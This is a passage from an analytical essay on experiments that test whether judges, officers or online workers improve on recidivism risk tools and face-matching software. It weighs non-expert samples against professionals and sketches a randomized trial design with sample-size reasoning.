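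Fogliato and colleagues' Pennsylvania records show how far sentences can diverge from predictions of rearrest. Each step up the state's offence gravity scale raised the odds that a judge would incarcerate the offender by 63%, but the odds that a worker would predict rearrest by only 5%. Judges incarcerated 68% of people charged with drug felonies and 21% of those charged with drug misdemeanours, although the two groups had almost the same rearrest rates (47% and 45%). Even if a tool changed judges' predictions exactly as it changed the workers', researchers could not infer from this how sentences would change.

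Lurie and Mulligan's third objection is ethical. They compare experiments with non-experts to drug trials that recruited only men because including women was more complicated. Those trials produced results faster, but policymakers who relied on them could harm the people left out. Researchers who want to study judges have to win their trust and show that the work will be useful. Lurie and Mulligan see this as a valuable check on the quality of the research.

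The case against using online workers is strongest when the aim is to predict how a tool will affect jail populations or racial disparities, and weaker when the aim is to study forecasting itself. Fogliato and colleagues accept that making a prediction is different from making a decision, but they would not be surprised if judges made similar mistakes when asked only to forecast.

### What non-experts can still show

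Random assignment is the main strength of these experiments. When chance decides which participants see a forecast, the forecast is the likely cause of any difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce. Field studies rarely use random assignment. Portela and colleagues point out that other things usually change when a court adopts a tool, which makes its effect hard to isolate. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the earlier studies of how scores affect judges relied on observational data or hypothetical cases.

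Experiments also avoid the problem of missing outcomes, because researchers choose cases in which they already know what happened.

Some findings recur across samples. Online workers were between 60% and 62.4% accurate in three studies using the Broward County records. In each of the main experiments where people saw a risk tool's forecast, they did worse than the tool alone. Nine in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city also did worse than their tool, although they had a full hearing and real responsibility. Many professionals therefore also seem to fail to improve on a tool, though they may fall short by a different margin than non-experts do.

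Findings about race are less consistent. Green and Chen's participants raised their forecasts more readily on the tool's advice for Black defendants than for White ones. Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same pattern and did not find it, although their workers wrongly predicted rearrest more often for Black offenders (60.7%) than for White offenders (46.5%). A court cannot assume that its own judges would respond to a tool as the participants in either experiment did.

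Researchers sometimes claim more than their samples allow. In Route Fifty's *AI pulls ahead in recidivism prediction* (2020), Jennifer Skeem, one of Lin's co-authors, said that risk tools are often more accurate than people "in contexts resembling real criminal justice settings". The experiment was more realistic because it gave participants more information and less feedback, but they were still online workers reading written descriptions. Skeem added that the result fits a long line of research comparing people with statistical tools. That consistency is a better argument for applying the result to professionals than the experiment alone.

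### A study that would settle the matter

A convincing trial would recruit serving officers or judges, preferably by drawing names from the staff list, since volunteers may be unusually keen or able. It would randomly assign them to work with or without the algorithm and run the algorithm alone on the same cases. Giving online workers the same task would show how well cheaper experiments with non-experts predict the results for professionals.

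A test of face matching should use cases from ordinary work and current software set to the agency's actual threshold. Researchers would have to add impostors whose identities they know, as when they sent students to passport officers in Sydney, but impostors should remain rare. Such a test requires a very large number of cases. Suppose the system makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and officers correct 40 of them but introduce 20 new ones. A result at least that good would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. In 1,000 cases, the same rates would give four corrections and two new errors, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about a third of the time.

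Even these figures hold only if the overrides are independent. If one gifted officer made most of the corrections, or one unusual face caused them, the evidence would be much weaker. The trial would therefore need many officers and many faces. A large airport should have enough of both, since Heathrow alone handled more than 235,000 international passengers a day in July 2023, according to Kokje and colleagues.

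Recidivism is harder to study because judges jail some of the people whose behaviour researchers want to observe. Prisoners about to finish their sentences would be better subjects, since they will be released whatever anyone predicts. In such an experiment, staff who had interviewed a prisoner would estimate the chance of a new offence, and a random half of the staff would see the tool's forecast first. Unlike online workers, the staff would have information that the tool lacked. This would test forecasting separately from punishment, but the results might not apply to judges, who often have only minutes with a defendant.

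A court trial could build on the one in Dane County by including many judges instead of a few. Each judge would record a forecast separately from the decision, so researchers could tell whether a judge who released a defendant doubted the score or accepted it but had another reason for the release. Some uncertainty would remain because outcomes for jailed defendants would be missing.

In either field, people using the algorithm should make fewer errors than either the algorithm or people alone, and the confidence intervals for both differences should exclude zero. Researchers should choose the measure of error in advance, including how much worse a missed impostor is than a delayed traveller.

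The trial would need only one more group to test fusion as well. People in this group would record an answer before seeing the algorithm's, and a formula would combine the two. The researchers would use one set of cases to choose the formula's weights and identify the most accurate people, then test both on new cases. They could repeat a facial recognition trial whenever an agency bought new software, but in a reoffending trial they would have to wait two or three years for the outcomes, and the agency might have replaced the tool by then.
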